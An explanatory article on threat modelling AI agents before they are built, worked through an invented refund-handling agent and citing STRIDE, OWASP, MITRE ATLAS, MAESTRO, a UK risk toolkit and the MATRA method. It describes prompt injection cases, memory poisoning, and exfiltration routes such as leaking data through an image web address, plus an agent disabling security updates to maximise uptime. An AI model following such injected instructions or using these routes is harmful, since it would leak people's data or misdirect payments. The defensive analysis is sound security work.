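# Threat modelling for AI agents before they are built: single risks, combined risks and repeated review

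## What threat modelling an AI agent involves

Threat modelling is a structured study of what a system is, what could go wrong with it, what to do about that, and whether those measures worked. Security engineers developed the practice for ordinary software, much of it at Microsoft from about 1999, and now apply it to AI agents. An agent is a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text to produce text, that is connected to tools, data and often memory, and that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which produces bad text when it goes wrong, an agent may already have sent that text to someone or made a payment.

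The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by fifteen practitioners, describes threat modelling as analysing "representations of a system" to identify security and privacy concerns. A representation can be a whiteboard sketch, so a team can start before writing any code.

### Four questions

Most modern threat modelling follows four questions. Adam Shostack, a security consultant and former Microsoft engineer, refined their wording between 2006 and 2014, and their present form first appeared in his book *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*. *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains why each question is worded as it is.

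1. "What are we working on?" The team answers with a picture or description of the system. Shostack avoids "building" here, because that word draws in everything already finished, which is expensive to change.
2. "What can go wrong?" The plain phrasing lets a manager and an engineer answer together without first arguing over what counts as a threat.
3. "What are we going to do about it?" The team can reduce a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. It can also drop a feature. Shostack's example is a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents and never uses them again.
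4. "Did we do a good job?" Shostack means this in two senses: whether the work was effective, and whether it was efficient.

The last question in the Manifesto, which Shostack co-wrote, requires only a "good enough" job. Shostack accepts that this helps organisations that are just starting, but thinks it draws attention away from longer-term results, such as whether tests and incident reports reveal fewer serious problems than before.

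### The refund agent and its parts

In an invented example, a public office receives refund requests by email and plans to build an agent to handle them. The agent will read incoming messages and attachments, look up customer records, pay refunds, send replies and keep notes between cases. A member of staff must approve any refund above £200.

To say what the office is working on, the team has to name the parts. ASD's ACSC, in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, lists the LLM itself, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. (ASD's ACSC is the Australian government's cyber security centre; five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote the guidance.) For the refund agent, a workable list is this:

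- The model turns text into text. By itself it cannot open a mailbox or move money.
- The instructions are a standing text, known as the system prompt, in which the office describes the job and its rules.
- The tools are functions the agent can call to read or change something outside the model. Here there are five: read mail, look up a record, pay a refund, send a reply, and read or write notes.
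- The memory is the store of notes that lasts from one case to the next.
- The credentials are the keys or tokens that give the agent access to the mailbox, the records and the payment system. Anyone who steals them can act as the agent, and the logs will look normal.
- The harness is the software that holds the rest together. Anthropic, in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, defines it as the system that lets a model act as an agent, by processing inputs, managing tool calls and returning results.

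The harness runs a loop, which Bolin (2026) describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The refund agent would work in much the same way. The harness combines the instructions, a list of the available tools and the new email into one prompt. The model then produces either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a search for the sender's record. If it produces a request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces a final message. Bolin notes that a single turn could include hundreds of tool calls.

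The loop matters for security because the model only proposes actions, while the harness and the tools carry them out. A £200 limit in the payment tool's code holds whatever the model produces, but the model may not follow the same limit if it is only in the system prompt. The office therefore puts the check in the payment tool. A restriction on one tool does not necessarily cover other tools. In Codex, as Bolin explains, the sandbox (a restricted environment) applies only to the built-in command-line tool, and tools from other providers have to enforce their own limits.

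### Drawing the data flows

A data flow diagram shows a system's processes, data stores and outside parties, and the data that moves between them. Such diagrams date back to the 1970s, before threat modelling. Security practitioners later added the trust boundary, a line marking where data or commands pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. The Shostack + Friends Blog's *Data Flow Diagrams 3.0* uses five symbols: a rectangle for a person or code outside the team's control, a rounded rectangle for a process, parallel lines for a data store, an arrow for a flow, and a dashed or dotted outline for a trust boundary.

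According to Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, the reason for drawing the boundaries is that calls crossing one often need authentication and authorisation, and the receiving side may have to treat the data as untrusted and check or block it.

In the refund office's diagram the agent sits in the middle, with these flows around it:

| Flow | What moves | Boundary it crosses |
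|---|---|---|
| Sender to agent | Email text and attachments | From the public into the office |
| Agent to customer records and back | A search, then a name, payment history and bank details | Between the agent and the office's database |
| Agent to payment system | Payee, account and amount, up to £200 | Between the agent and the office's money |
| Agent to approver, then approver to payment system | A proposed refund above £200 with the agent's summary, then a yes or no | Between the agent and a member of staff |
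| Agent to sender | The reply | From the office out to the public |
| Agent to notes and back | Remarks on one case, which return during later ones | Between one person's case and another's |

The last row is easy to miss because the notes look internal, but a sentence from a stranger's email can get into them and reappear weeks later in someone else's case, looking like the office's own remark. The approver's row also has a weakness, because if the approver sees only the agent's summary, they are relying on the agent they are supposed to check.

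Both problems involve more than one component. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* reports that many teams find AI systems more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at their most obvious boundaries. It advises modelling the system as it really operates, including how the prompt is assembled and how the software enforces human approval.

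### Text that becomes an instruction

The arrow from the sender needs the closest look, because an LLM may follow instructions that arrive along it. Prompt injection is text that an agent receives as data but follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) reports an early demonstration by Riley Goodside. The prompt told GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore that request and output a taunt, which the model did.

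An injection is direct when the attacker personally enters it into the system, and indirect when it arrives in a document, web page or tool result. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it on real products. They steered Bing's chat assistant using only hidden text on a web page. They noted that injections could also arrive by email, and that an assistant that both reads and sends email could spread one from person to person like a computer worm.

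In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that asks an LLM to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV ordering the system to approve it for interview. The equivalent for the refund office would be a scanned receipt with a line of white text saying that staff have already approved the claim.

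Such a line doesn't have to make the model do anything it would normally refuse. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety policies. Paying refunds is the refund agent's job, so a model that handles dangerous topics safely could still pay the wrong person.

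NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes many of the weaknesses in LLM applications to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. It likens this to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C considers the comparison dangerous because developers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the input as a command. There is no such guarantee with an LLM, which only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far. Filters for known phrases do little because an attacker can always reword the attack.

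The two accounts agree about the flaw but differ in what they lead a team to expect. David C's is the safer basis for a plan. Such a plan assumes that some injections will succeed and limits what the agent can do when one does.

That is a case for least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the access its task needs. ASD's ACSC gives two examples of too much access: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. How dangerous a piece of text is depends more on the system's access than on the wording. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that the same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

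David C passes on a stricter rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when an LLM processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The refund agent as drawn breaks this rule because it reads mail from anyone while having access to the payment system, which the office would not open to everyone. ASD's ACSC is stricter still, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Before it starts building, the office should at least recognise that it could separate reading from paying, send more refunds to a person, or use a web form and a clerk instead.

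### Where methods for ordinary software strain

The shared channel makes it harder to check data at the trust boundary, which is a basic practice in software security. A conventional program can check that an amount is a number and a date is a date, but the text of an email has no fixed format to check. An honest customer who has changed banks and a thief can both write "Please use my new account", and no filter can distinguish the two requests from the words alone.

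According to ASD's ACSC, an agent can also respond to identical prompts with different actions because of randomness in the model, differences in the surrounding text or changes in the environment. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row, so one good test run is weak evidence that the agent is reliable. Rare failures matter too, because something that happens once in a million interactions may, as Microsoft points out, happen thousands of times a day in a global product. Even the much smaller refund office would have a mishandled case about every two days if it received 500 emails a day and the agent mishandled one in a thousand.

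An agent chooses each step based on the result of the last, so its designers cannot trace every possible order of events as they can in an ordinary program, where they wrote the paths themselves. ASD's ACSC warns that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated, turning a minor error into a major one. With five tools and ten calls, the refund agent has 5¹⁰ possible sequences, nearly ten million. Most would be pointless or harmless, but although the team can list the tools, there are too many sequences to check one at a time.

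A threat model that considers only attackers will miss harm that occurs without one. ASD's ACSC describes an agent whose goal is to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they cause reboots. The refund office could create the same problem by judging its agent on how fast it closes cases, since the fastest way to close a small claim is to pay it. Users can also contribute to harm through overreliance, which Microsoft lists among the common accidents. They accept wrong outputs, typically because the design makes errors hard to spot. An approver with forty neat summaries to review in a morning faces this risk.

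### Before development, and in combination

"Before development" means the period when the agent's purpose, data, tools and permissions are still easy to change. Shostack compares threat modelling to measuring twice before cutting, and adds that software which other software depends on is especially expensive to alter because each change forces others. Finding a problem late also leaves fewer options and starts arguments about priority. Microsoft's design guidance says that adding security during design is much cheaper and less risky than adding it later, though neither source puts a figure on the saving. ASD's ACSC asks practitioners to anticipate risks and build in mitigations before development and deployment. For the refund office, dropping the notes between cases means changing one line of a proposal today, but would be a project in a year's time, when staff rely on the notes. The Threat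 Modeling Manifesto asks for analysis that is both early and frequent, which for an agent means returning to it at later stages of its life.

"In combination" refers to risks that interact, so that their joint likelihood or harm differs from what their separate assessments suggest. In one scenario from ASD's ACSC, an organisation's support agent includes a third-party scheduling component that nobody reviewed properly. The agent relies on permission decisions saved at start-up, and its environment is poorly separated from those of other agents. An attacker who compromises the scheduling component uses the saved permissions to reach account functions, then moves across to the agents that handle billing and refunds, with each flaw making the next one worse. The refund agent could face a less obvious combination. A false remark in the notes is a nuisance, and a wrong payment below £200 is a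 small loss, but a false remark that prompts a small wrong payment in case after case is more serious. Shostack warns that practitioners who worry about missing such "compositional threats" tend to study ever larger views of the system, and that the team can act on a smaller share of what they find.

Practitioners analyse threats in four main ways. Some list threats, often from a threat catalogue (a published collection of known ones), and score them one by one. Some trace how threats join into a path to harm, for instance with an attack tree, which breaks one harm down into the steps that lead to it. Others study who controls what in the system, which also covers failures that need no attacker. Others rule out risky combinations of capabilities from the start, whatever the particular threat. Practitioners disagree about how much a team can find before it builds the agent. Even ASD's ACSC,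 which wants risks anticipated that early, concedes that unpredictable behaviour makes them difficult to assess fully before deployment. Practitioners also disagree about whether risks judged separately predict the risk of the whole system.

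## Listing threats and scoring them one by one

A team that works from a threat catalogue goes through a published list and writes down each threat that could affect its design. It then scores those threats one at a time and deals with the highest-scoring ones first. Nobody on the team has to be an expert on attacks, because the people who compiled the list have already collected that knowledge.

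### What a catalogue is good for

A list reminds people of threats they would otherwise forget. The refund office's staff know about forged receipts, but they may not think of the agent's logs, which do not appear in their diagram. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) includes data leaking through logs and monitoring dashboards among the threats to agents. Anyone who reads that entry will want to know where the refund agent's logs go and whether they contain bank details.

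Non-specialists can also use a list. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a non-profit that publishes free security advice, follows no formal methodology, so as not to deter newcomers. It leads readers to the relevant threats through questions. For example, a caseworker who has read the proposal could say whether the agent works out its own steps and whether it relies on stored memory.

Shared names also make results comparable between projects. In the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), the Government Digital Service encourages departments to keep and share a central log of AI risks, so that officials can see where research into causes and treatments would help most. That is much harder if two departments describe the same problem in different words. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, writes in its short review *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that teams without a shared vocabulary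 often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. This claim is based on the firm's experience rather than a measurement, and teams can also go through a good catalogue without thinking.

### STRIDE, element by element

STRIDE is an older list from Microsoft, and its name is made from the initials of six kinds of threat. Each has an obvious counterpart at the refund office:

- **Spoofing** is pretending to be someone else. A thief writes from an address that looks like a customer's.
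- **Tampering** is changing data or code without permission. Someone alters the agent's notes.
- **Repudiation** is denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise. A customer denies having asked for a change of bank account.
- **Information disclosure** is showing data to the wrong person. A reply contains another customer's address.
- **Denial of service** is making a system unusable. Someone floods the mailbox with huge attachments.
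- **Elevation of privilege** is gaining rights one should not have. A stranger's email gets the agent to use its access to the payment system.

Teams often apply the list to each element of the data flow diagram. Under a common rule of thumb, spoofing and repudiation apply to outside parties, all six threats apply to processes, and tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data stores and data flows. Repudiation also applies to data stores that hold logs.

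The refund diagram has two outside parties (the sender and the approver), two processes (the agent and the payment system), two stores (the customer records and the notes) and nine one-way flows. That makes 4 + 12 + 6 + 27 = 49 questions. Many have dull answers, but going through them all makes the team consider parts of the system it might have skipped. For example, asking about tampering on the flow from the agent to the approver raises the possibility that an email has influenced the summary the approver relies on.

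Huang considers STRIDE a solid starting point that must be extended considerably for agents, because it omits attacks specific to machine learning and handles autonomous behaviour poorly. The refund agent illustrates these gaps. A team would list a malicious email under "elevation of privilege" only if it already knew that an agent may follow text as a command, because the category describes the result and not the mechanism. None of the six categories covers an approver who clicks "yes" out of habit, or an agent that pays doubtful claims because the office rewards speed.

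### What the agent catalogues add

OWASP fills many of these gaps with seventeen threats, numbered T1 to T17, each with a description and suggested mitigations. One is memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in an agent's memory. In one of the guide's scenarios, an attacker puts incorrect refund policies into memory shared by customer service agents, and other agents then rely on them, which leads to financial loss and disputes. The refund office's notes are vulnerable to much the same attack.

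The mitigations in OWASP's guide can be as useful as the threats it lists. For tool misuse, where an attacker gets an agent to abuse tools it is allowed to use, the guide recommends limiting how often the agent can call them. That should prompt the refund team to check its payment tool, which limits the size of each payment but not the number of payments. The guide relies on OWASP's other lists to cover threats to ordinary software, so an office that used only this guide could overlook a badly secured database.

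A shorter list came out with this version of the guide in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce its ten entries and name an incident or demonstrated attack for six of them. For the hijacking of an agent's goals they cite EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data. Another entry covers polished explanations that mislead people into approving harmful actions, much like the refund office's approval problem. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors and offers the Top 10 as "a clear starting point", which seems the right use for it. The Top 10 lacks the longer guide's entry for actions that nobody can trace afterwards, which an office paying out public money would want.

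MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, arranges its ATLAS catalogue around what attackers do. A tactic is an attacker's aim at some stage, such as getting in or stealing data, and a technique is a way of achieving it. MITRE (2026) used ATLAS to investigate OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts across its user's systems. For each technique, the investigators recorded the tactic, the weakness in OpenClaw, the technique's maturity and the mitigations. They listed poisoning an agent's memory under persistence, the tactic of keeping a foothold. The weakness was that OpenClaw stored web pages, user commands and output from add-ons in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry dates. The mitigations included logging, hardening the memory and separating the agent's components. The refund team could reuse nearly all of that entry for its notes.

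The most distinctive part of an ATLAS entry is its maturity, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. "Feasible" techniques have worked in research, "demonstrated" ones in a realistic test, and "realized" ones in a real attack. In the OpenClaw investigation, MITRE used maturity as a proxy for real-world likelihood. This helps a team that has no incidents of its own, but maturity is only a rough guide to likelihood. Attackers may never try a technique on a small refund office even if it once worked against a famous product, and a new, untested technique may work on the first attempt.

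MITRE ATLAS also keeps gaining new entries. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that one phase of work helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. ATLAS now has monthly releases, so a team should record which version it used.

MAESTRO, which Huang proposed through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, sorts threats by the part of the system they affect. It has seven layers:

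1. foundation models, the general-purpose models underneath an agent
2. data operations, including databases and other stores
3. agent frameworks, the toolkits for building agents
4. deployment and infrastructure
5. evaluation and observability, meaning testing and monitoring
6. security and compliance, which cuts across all the others
7. the agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and business applications

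The team lists threats for each layer and then considers how the layers interact. The leak through logs belongs to the fifth layer, which the refund office forgot to draw. Going through the layers also helps the office see how much of the agent it does not control, since it will probably rent the model and the infrastructure and may take the framework from someone else. OWASP describes MAESTRO as a comprehensive extension of STRIDE and suggests that practitioners consider it, but does not follow it because its scope is wider and any methodology can create a barrier. A small office with one agent will probably find it easier to start with OWASP's questions.

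A team can also start from what its agent is able to do. CSA Singapore's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), an addendum to the Cyber Security Agency's 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems, identifies and assesses risks by the agent's capabilities. Teams map the agent's workflow to find where an attacker could exploit it. The addendum then provides controls for each stage of development and worked examples, including client onboarding and fraud detection. For the refund workflow, the team would ask what the agent can do at each step, from reading an email to writing a note, and who might exploit that ability.

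Working by capability also leaves fewer threats to consider from the longer catalogues. The refund agent does not write or run code or work with other agents, so the office can set aside OWASP's entry on code attacks (T11) and its three entries on multi-agent systems (T12 to T14). It should record why, because those threats will apply if someone later gives the agent the relevant capabilities.

### Scoring with the UK toolkit

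A catalogue helps a team find threats but does not rank them for a particular office. The UK government published its toolkit in September 2026 to help public bodies with that step as well as with finding risks. It defines a risk as a potential future event that affects an organisation's objectives, and asks teams to identify as many scenarios as possible, however unlikely. Nine categories guide the search:

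- financial
- legal and regulatory compliance
- transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning whether people can challenge a decision and have it put right
- technical robustness
- security
- people and the environment

This covers much more than the security catalogues do. For example, someone going through the fairness questions might ask whether the refund agent treats claims in poor English differently, which can happen without an attacker.

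The team then scores each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. The toolkit gives a probability band for each likelihood level. It uses several measures for impact, including financial loss, downtime, complaints and media coverage.

| Level | Likelihood | Probability | Impact | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rare | Under 5% | Negligible | Under £10,000 |
| 2 | Unlikely | 5% to 20% | Minor | £10,000 to £50,000 |
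| 3 | Possible | 20% to 50% | Moderate | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| 4 | Likely | 50% to 80% | Major | £200,000 to £1 million |
| 5 | Almost certain | Over 80% | Catastrophic | Over £1 million |

The risk score is the likelihood multiplied by the impact, so it runs from 1 to 25. If a risk has several outcomes, the team can weight them or use the highest impact. The team can also weight some categories more than others.

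These probabilities have no time period, so the office has to choose one, because an event that is unlikely this month may be almost certain within five years. The office may also want smaller impact bands. On the toolkit's scale, a cost to citizens of under £1,000 is negligible, but £150 may matter a lot to a customer who is waiting for it to pay a bill.

The UK government acknowledges that likelihood is hard to estimate for a new kind of system. It recommends combining historical data, analysis of the model, expert judgement and experiments during early trials. Before development the office has no agent to experiment on, but records of its present service can show how often people submit false claims and how often clerks send letters to the wrong address.

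Before choosing treatments, the team compares each risk with the organisation's risk appetite, the amount of risk it is willing to take. The toolkit has five levels of appetite (averse, minimal, cautious, open and eager), with separate descriptions for most categories. Ideally, the departmental board signs them off. The UK government reports that defining appetite is considered the hardest part of any such exercise.

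An organisation's risk appetite can settle early whether to build an agent. At the "averse" level for security, an organisation tolerates no loss or damage from threats such as prompt injection. Since no known filter reliably stops prompt injection, an averse office should not build an agent that reads public email and makes payments. A "cautious" office could accept a limited risk with appropriate security measures.

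### Six risks of the refund agent

Suppose the refund office is cautious and turns that into a rule. Before launch, it must treat any risk that scores 12 or more, and it may accept anything lower. The rule and the scores below are illustrative. The scores cover the agent's first year, and each is set on the assumption that the rest of the system works as intended.

| Risk | Closest OWASP threat | Toolkit category | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
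|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: hidden instructions in an email | Goal manipulation (T6) | Security | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| R2: lookup can read every customer's record | Privilege compromise (T3) | Legal and regulatory compliance | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| R3: replies can go to any address | Tool misuse (T2) | Security | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| R4: the £200 limit applies per payment, not per day | Tool misuse (T2) | Financial | 3 | 2 | 6 |
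| R5: notes carry over between cases | Memory poisoning (T1) | Technical robustness | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| R6: staff approve by habit | Overwhelming the human in the loop (T10) | Accountability and governance | 4 | 2 | 8 |

For hidden instructions (R1), the office assumes that at least one attempt will succeed among the more than 100,000 emails it receives in a year. Losing one payment of up to £200 would have a negligible impact, but a story in the local press would have a minor impact, so the team uses the higher rating.

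Access to every record (R2) does no harm while the agent looks up only the customer it is dealing with, so its likelihood is low. Its impact is higher because a leak of many records would bring complaints and serious press coverage. A reply to the wrong address (R3) is much more likely, but it would normally expose only one person's details.

For the limit on each payment (R4), the team imagines someone splitting a large claim into small ones. The "minor" band runs from £10,000 to £50,000, which is 50 to 250 payments of £200. If a remark in the notes (R5) leads to a wrong decision in a later case, the team expects the customer to complain and a clerk to correct it. Approval by habit (R6) is likely in an office where one person reads forty summaries in a morning, although most of the refunds concerned are only a little above £200. OWASP's matching threat involves an attacker who exploits the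 limits of human attention, but here an ordinary workload is enough to cause approval by habit.

None of the six scores reaches 12, so under its own rule the office could accept all the risks and build the agent as drawn. But two sensible people could easily differ by one level when scoring. If the team raised every impact by one level, R1 would go from 10 to 15, and R3 and R6 from 8 to 12, so half the list would need treatment. The reasons behind a score therefore matter more than the number, and the toolkit's workbook has space to record both the assessment and the treatment.

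The UK government groups treatments into four kinds, which match the options under Shostack's third question (eliminate, reduce, transfer or accept):

- **Avoidance:** the office could drop the notes and with them the risk that one case affects another.
- **Limitation:** a daily cap in the payment tool would limit repeated small payments, and a rule that replies go only to the address on the customer's record would limit misdirected ones.
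- **Transference:** a contract might make the payment provider bear part of the loss from fraud.
- **Acceptance:** the office could take no further action on a risk that falls within its tolerance.

The toolkit also recommends a response plan, which it calls an important and often overlooked option. The refund office's plan would cover who can switch off the agent's payments and how quickly the bank can recall a payment. A daily cap is easy enough to add now, even though it is not required at this score. Under the toolkit, teams should reassess risks throughout a system's life.

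### Multiplying ranks

The scores from 1 to 5 rank risks but don't measure how much larger one is than another. In the toolkit's financial bands, an impact of 4 is about twenty times as large as an impact of 2, not twice, because level 2 starts at £10,000 and level 4 at £200,000. Multiplying ranks as if they were quantities can therefore put risks in the wrong order.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, is a well-known critique of such scoring. It shows that a risk matrix, which is a grid of likelihood against impact, can rate the smaller of two risks higher. Where frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, using a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Many organisations face this pattern, with small errors every week and a disaster once a decade.

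Two invented risks show how this happens with the toolkit's own bands. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the loss in pounds.

| Risk | Probability | Loss | Likelihood × impact | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and small | 81% | £11,000 | 5 × 2 | 10 | £8,910 |
| Rare and large | 19% | £950,000 | 2 × 4 | 8 | £180,500 |

The frequent risk gets the higher score, although the rare one has an expected loss about twenty times as large. Hidden instructions (R1) and access to every record (R2) have the same ranks as these two risks in the refund office's table. Their scores of 10 and 8 are therefore no reason to think R2 is less serious, although the example does not prove that it is worse. Weighting the categories would not help if both risks were in the same category, because it would change both scores by the same factor.

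Defenders of scoring can reply that the scores should be treated as rough, because a team that has never run an agent cannot know that a probability is 19%, and some harms, such as lost public trust, have no agreed monetary value. Rough scores still sort a long list of threats into groups and give people who disagree something definite to discuss.

That is a good reason to use ranks, but a weaker reason to multiply them. The office can show likelihood and impact side by side and discuss every risk with an impact of 4 or 5, whatever the product of the two scores. Where it can estimate even a rough range for the amount of money at stake, it should multiply that amount by the probability. In this case the office would look at R2 before launch, even though its score of 8 is well below the threshold.

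### Rows that depend on one another

Even if every estimate were accurate, separate scores would not show how one risk can affect another. Each risk is scored as if the rest of the system works as intended, but another row may describe how it fails. For instance, R2 is rated unlikely on the assumption that the agent looks up only the records it needs, but a hidden instruction could make it look up others.

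A threat catalogue can list a combination of risks as a single entry, provided that someone has already noticed the combination. OWASP warns that an agent can get around controls by chaining tools, even when each tool enforces its own restrictions. In its example, an agent retrieves sensitive data with one tool and then includes it in a response that a user can see. Sotiropoulos and colleagues have a separate entry for cascading failures, in which false signals spread through automated processes with growing effect. One of the weaknesses MITRE recorded in OpenClaw is a single agent that takes in untrusted input, carries out highly privileged actions and has access to shared memory.

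As a longer-term answer, the UK government's central AI risk team is mapping the causes of common AI risks to help departments address those causes. Such a map can show when two rows share a cause, which their scores can't show. Because it covers common scenarios, it may still miss a link that exists only in one office's design.

MAESTRO goes further because its method includes looking for cross-layer threats, where a weakness in one layer can lead to harm in another. At the refund office, a false remark in the notes, which is in the data operations layer, causes a payment in the agent ecosystem layer. A team that studied how those two layers affect each other would have a good chance of finding the connection.

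Some connections, however, lie within a single layer. Huang places both the manipulation of an agent's goals and the misuse of its tools in the ecosystem layer. Hidden instructions (R1), replies to any address (R3) and the limit on each payment (R4) would therefore all fall in that layer, and checking the boundaries between layers would miss any connections between them. To find out whether one leads to another, the team has to follow events in order from the email to the payment.

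## Tracing how threats join into a path to harm

Following events forwards from an email quickly becomes unmanageable, because the refund agent's five tools allow nearly ten million sequences of ten calls. Starting from a harm and working back is much easier. Suppose the harm is that a stranger receives other customers' bank details. Only the reply tool and the payment tool reach anyone outside the office, and a payment carries only a payee, an account and an amount. The details would have to leave in a reply, so the team can ignore every sequence that doesn't end in one.

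An attack path is an ordered chain of steps from an entry point to a harm, and an attack tree brings together the paths to one harm. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, argue that trees also make threats easier to score. Entries in a list tend to be too vague to judge their likelihood easily, and they seldom explain how a threat to one component leads to a person being harmed. In one of their examples, an attacker plants a prompt in a knowledge base that a medical assistant consults. An analyst can score this threat after adding the precondition (the system uses outside content without cleaning it), the attacker's action, and the result (the assistant recommends a drug that is unsafe for the patient). The same precondition could also let false medical information into the knowledge base, which is a second threat. A list would probably put the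 two threats in separate rows with separate fixes.

### AND, OR and ordered AND

Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, explained the method with a locked safe. The attacker's goal, an open safe, is at the top, and below it are four ways to achieve it, including cutting the safe open and learning the combination. The goal is an OR node because any one of them is enough. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which is an AND node because the attacker has to listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it.

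Many analysts now also use an ordered AND, often written SAND for "sequential AND", in which the steps must happen in a particular order. Attack trees for agents often need it. For example, the refund agent can't send out bank details before looking them up. In *Attack Trees*, a chapter of the book that set out his four questions, Shostack (2014) complains that people show AND, OR and sequence inconsistently, which makes a new tree slower to understand. Labelling every node solves most of this problem.

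Analysts then give values to the lowest nodes and combine them upwards. In Schneier's example the values are costs, so an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest alternative and an AND node adds up the costs of its parts. The cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. Schneier then supposes that the owner pays this person more, so that a bribe would cost $80,000. The cost of the attack rises only to $60,000, because it is now cheaper to hire thugs to threaten the person. Blocking the cheapest route raises the attacker's cost by no more than the difference between that route and the next cheapest, which matters for any agent with several ways to send data out.

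### MATRA's four stages

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, adapt a general NIST guide on risk assessment to AI agents. Their method has four stages:

1. System analysis. The team draws a data flow diagram and uses it to list the assets that need protection, such as databases and credentials.
2. Impact assessment. The team decides who or what could plausibly cause harm, including accidents. For each asset, the people responsible for the system then rate how bad a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would be (low, moderate or high). The results become impact scenarios, each of which names an asset and a concrete harm.
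3. Attack tree construction. The team breaks each scenario into objectives that must all succeed. Below each objective it puts the techniques that could achieve it, taken from threat catalogues, and below those the specific routes that exist in this system.
4. Risk quantification. The team rates the likelihood of each route and combines the ratings.

The team uses two lookup tables to rate a route. The first compares the attacker's capability with the skill the route needs. The second combines that result with the chance that the route still works despite the existing controls. For example, an attacker of low capability is a moderate fit for a route that needs moderate skill. The second table then gives a high likelihood if no control blocks the route, and a low one if a control blocks it effectively. Accidents have no attacker, so the team rates how likely the event is to occur by itself.

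The rule for combining routes is short. If Lᵢⱼ is the likelihood of route j to objective i, the likelihood of the whole scenario is

L = minᵢ ( maxⱼ Lᵢⱼ )

For each objective, the team takes the likelihood of the most likely route, since an attacker will choose the easiest one. It then takes the lowest of these likelihoods, since the attacker must achieve every objective, including the hardest. It multiplies that likelihood by impact to get the risk score. Low counts as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3, so the score runs from 1 to 9.

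This scoring again multiplies ranks, so it has the weaknesses that Cox described. A score of 3 can mean a likely but minor harm or an unlikely but severe one. Van hamme and colleagues keep their scales deliberately coarse and record a rating for every node, so a reader can at least check where a score came from.

### What controls changed in OpenClaw

Van hamme and colleagues tried the method on OpenClaw, an agent MITRE also investigated. In their scenario, a developer who runs a small online booking business uses OpenClaw as an assistant. The agent reads and answers customers' emails, runs commands on the developer's computer and can query the live customer database. The developer gives it instructions through Telegram, a messaging app. The analysis of seven assets produced nine impact scenarios, eight of them with a high impact.

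The most detailed one concerns theft of customer data. A malicious customer sends a support email with hidden instructions in an attachment. For the attack to succeed, the instructions have to steer the agent, and the agent has to get the data out. It could send the data with a command-line program, by email, or in the web address of an image. Telegram fetches the image automatically when it displays the agent's message, so the data reaches the attacker's server without a click.

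A second scenario needs no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a database command that leaves out the word "unpaid", so it also cancels paid bookings and triggers mistaken notices and refunds. In a third scenario, a competitor hides an instruction in a web page that the developer asks the agent to research. The agent then runs a query that matches every booking with every other booking, which overloads the database and takes the whole business offline.

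| Scenario | Controls | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data stolen | None (default) | High | 9 |
| Customer data stolen | Sandbox without network access | High | 9 |
| Customer data stolen | Sandbox, list of allowed email recipients, cleaning of outgoing messages | Low | 3 |
| Bookings wrongly cancelled | None (default) | Moderate | 6 |
| Bookings wrongly cancelled | Read-only access to the database | Low | 3 |
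| Database overloaded | None (default) | High | 9 |
| Database overloaded | Limits on query time, query cost and connections | Low | 3 |

The sandbox alone does not lower the score for data theft because it closes only one of the routes. The email tool and the image trick both run outside it, so the highest likelihood among the routes does not change. The sandbox is still needed, because if the developer had installed only the other two controls, the command-line route would have stayed open and the risk would still have been 9. A team that tested these controls one at a time could have rejected all three because none lowers the score by itself.

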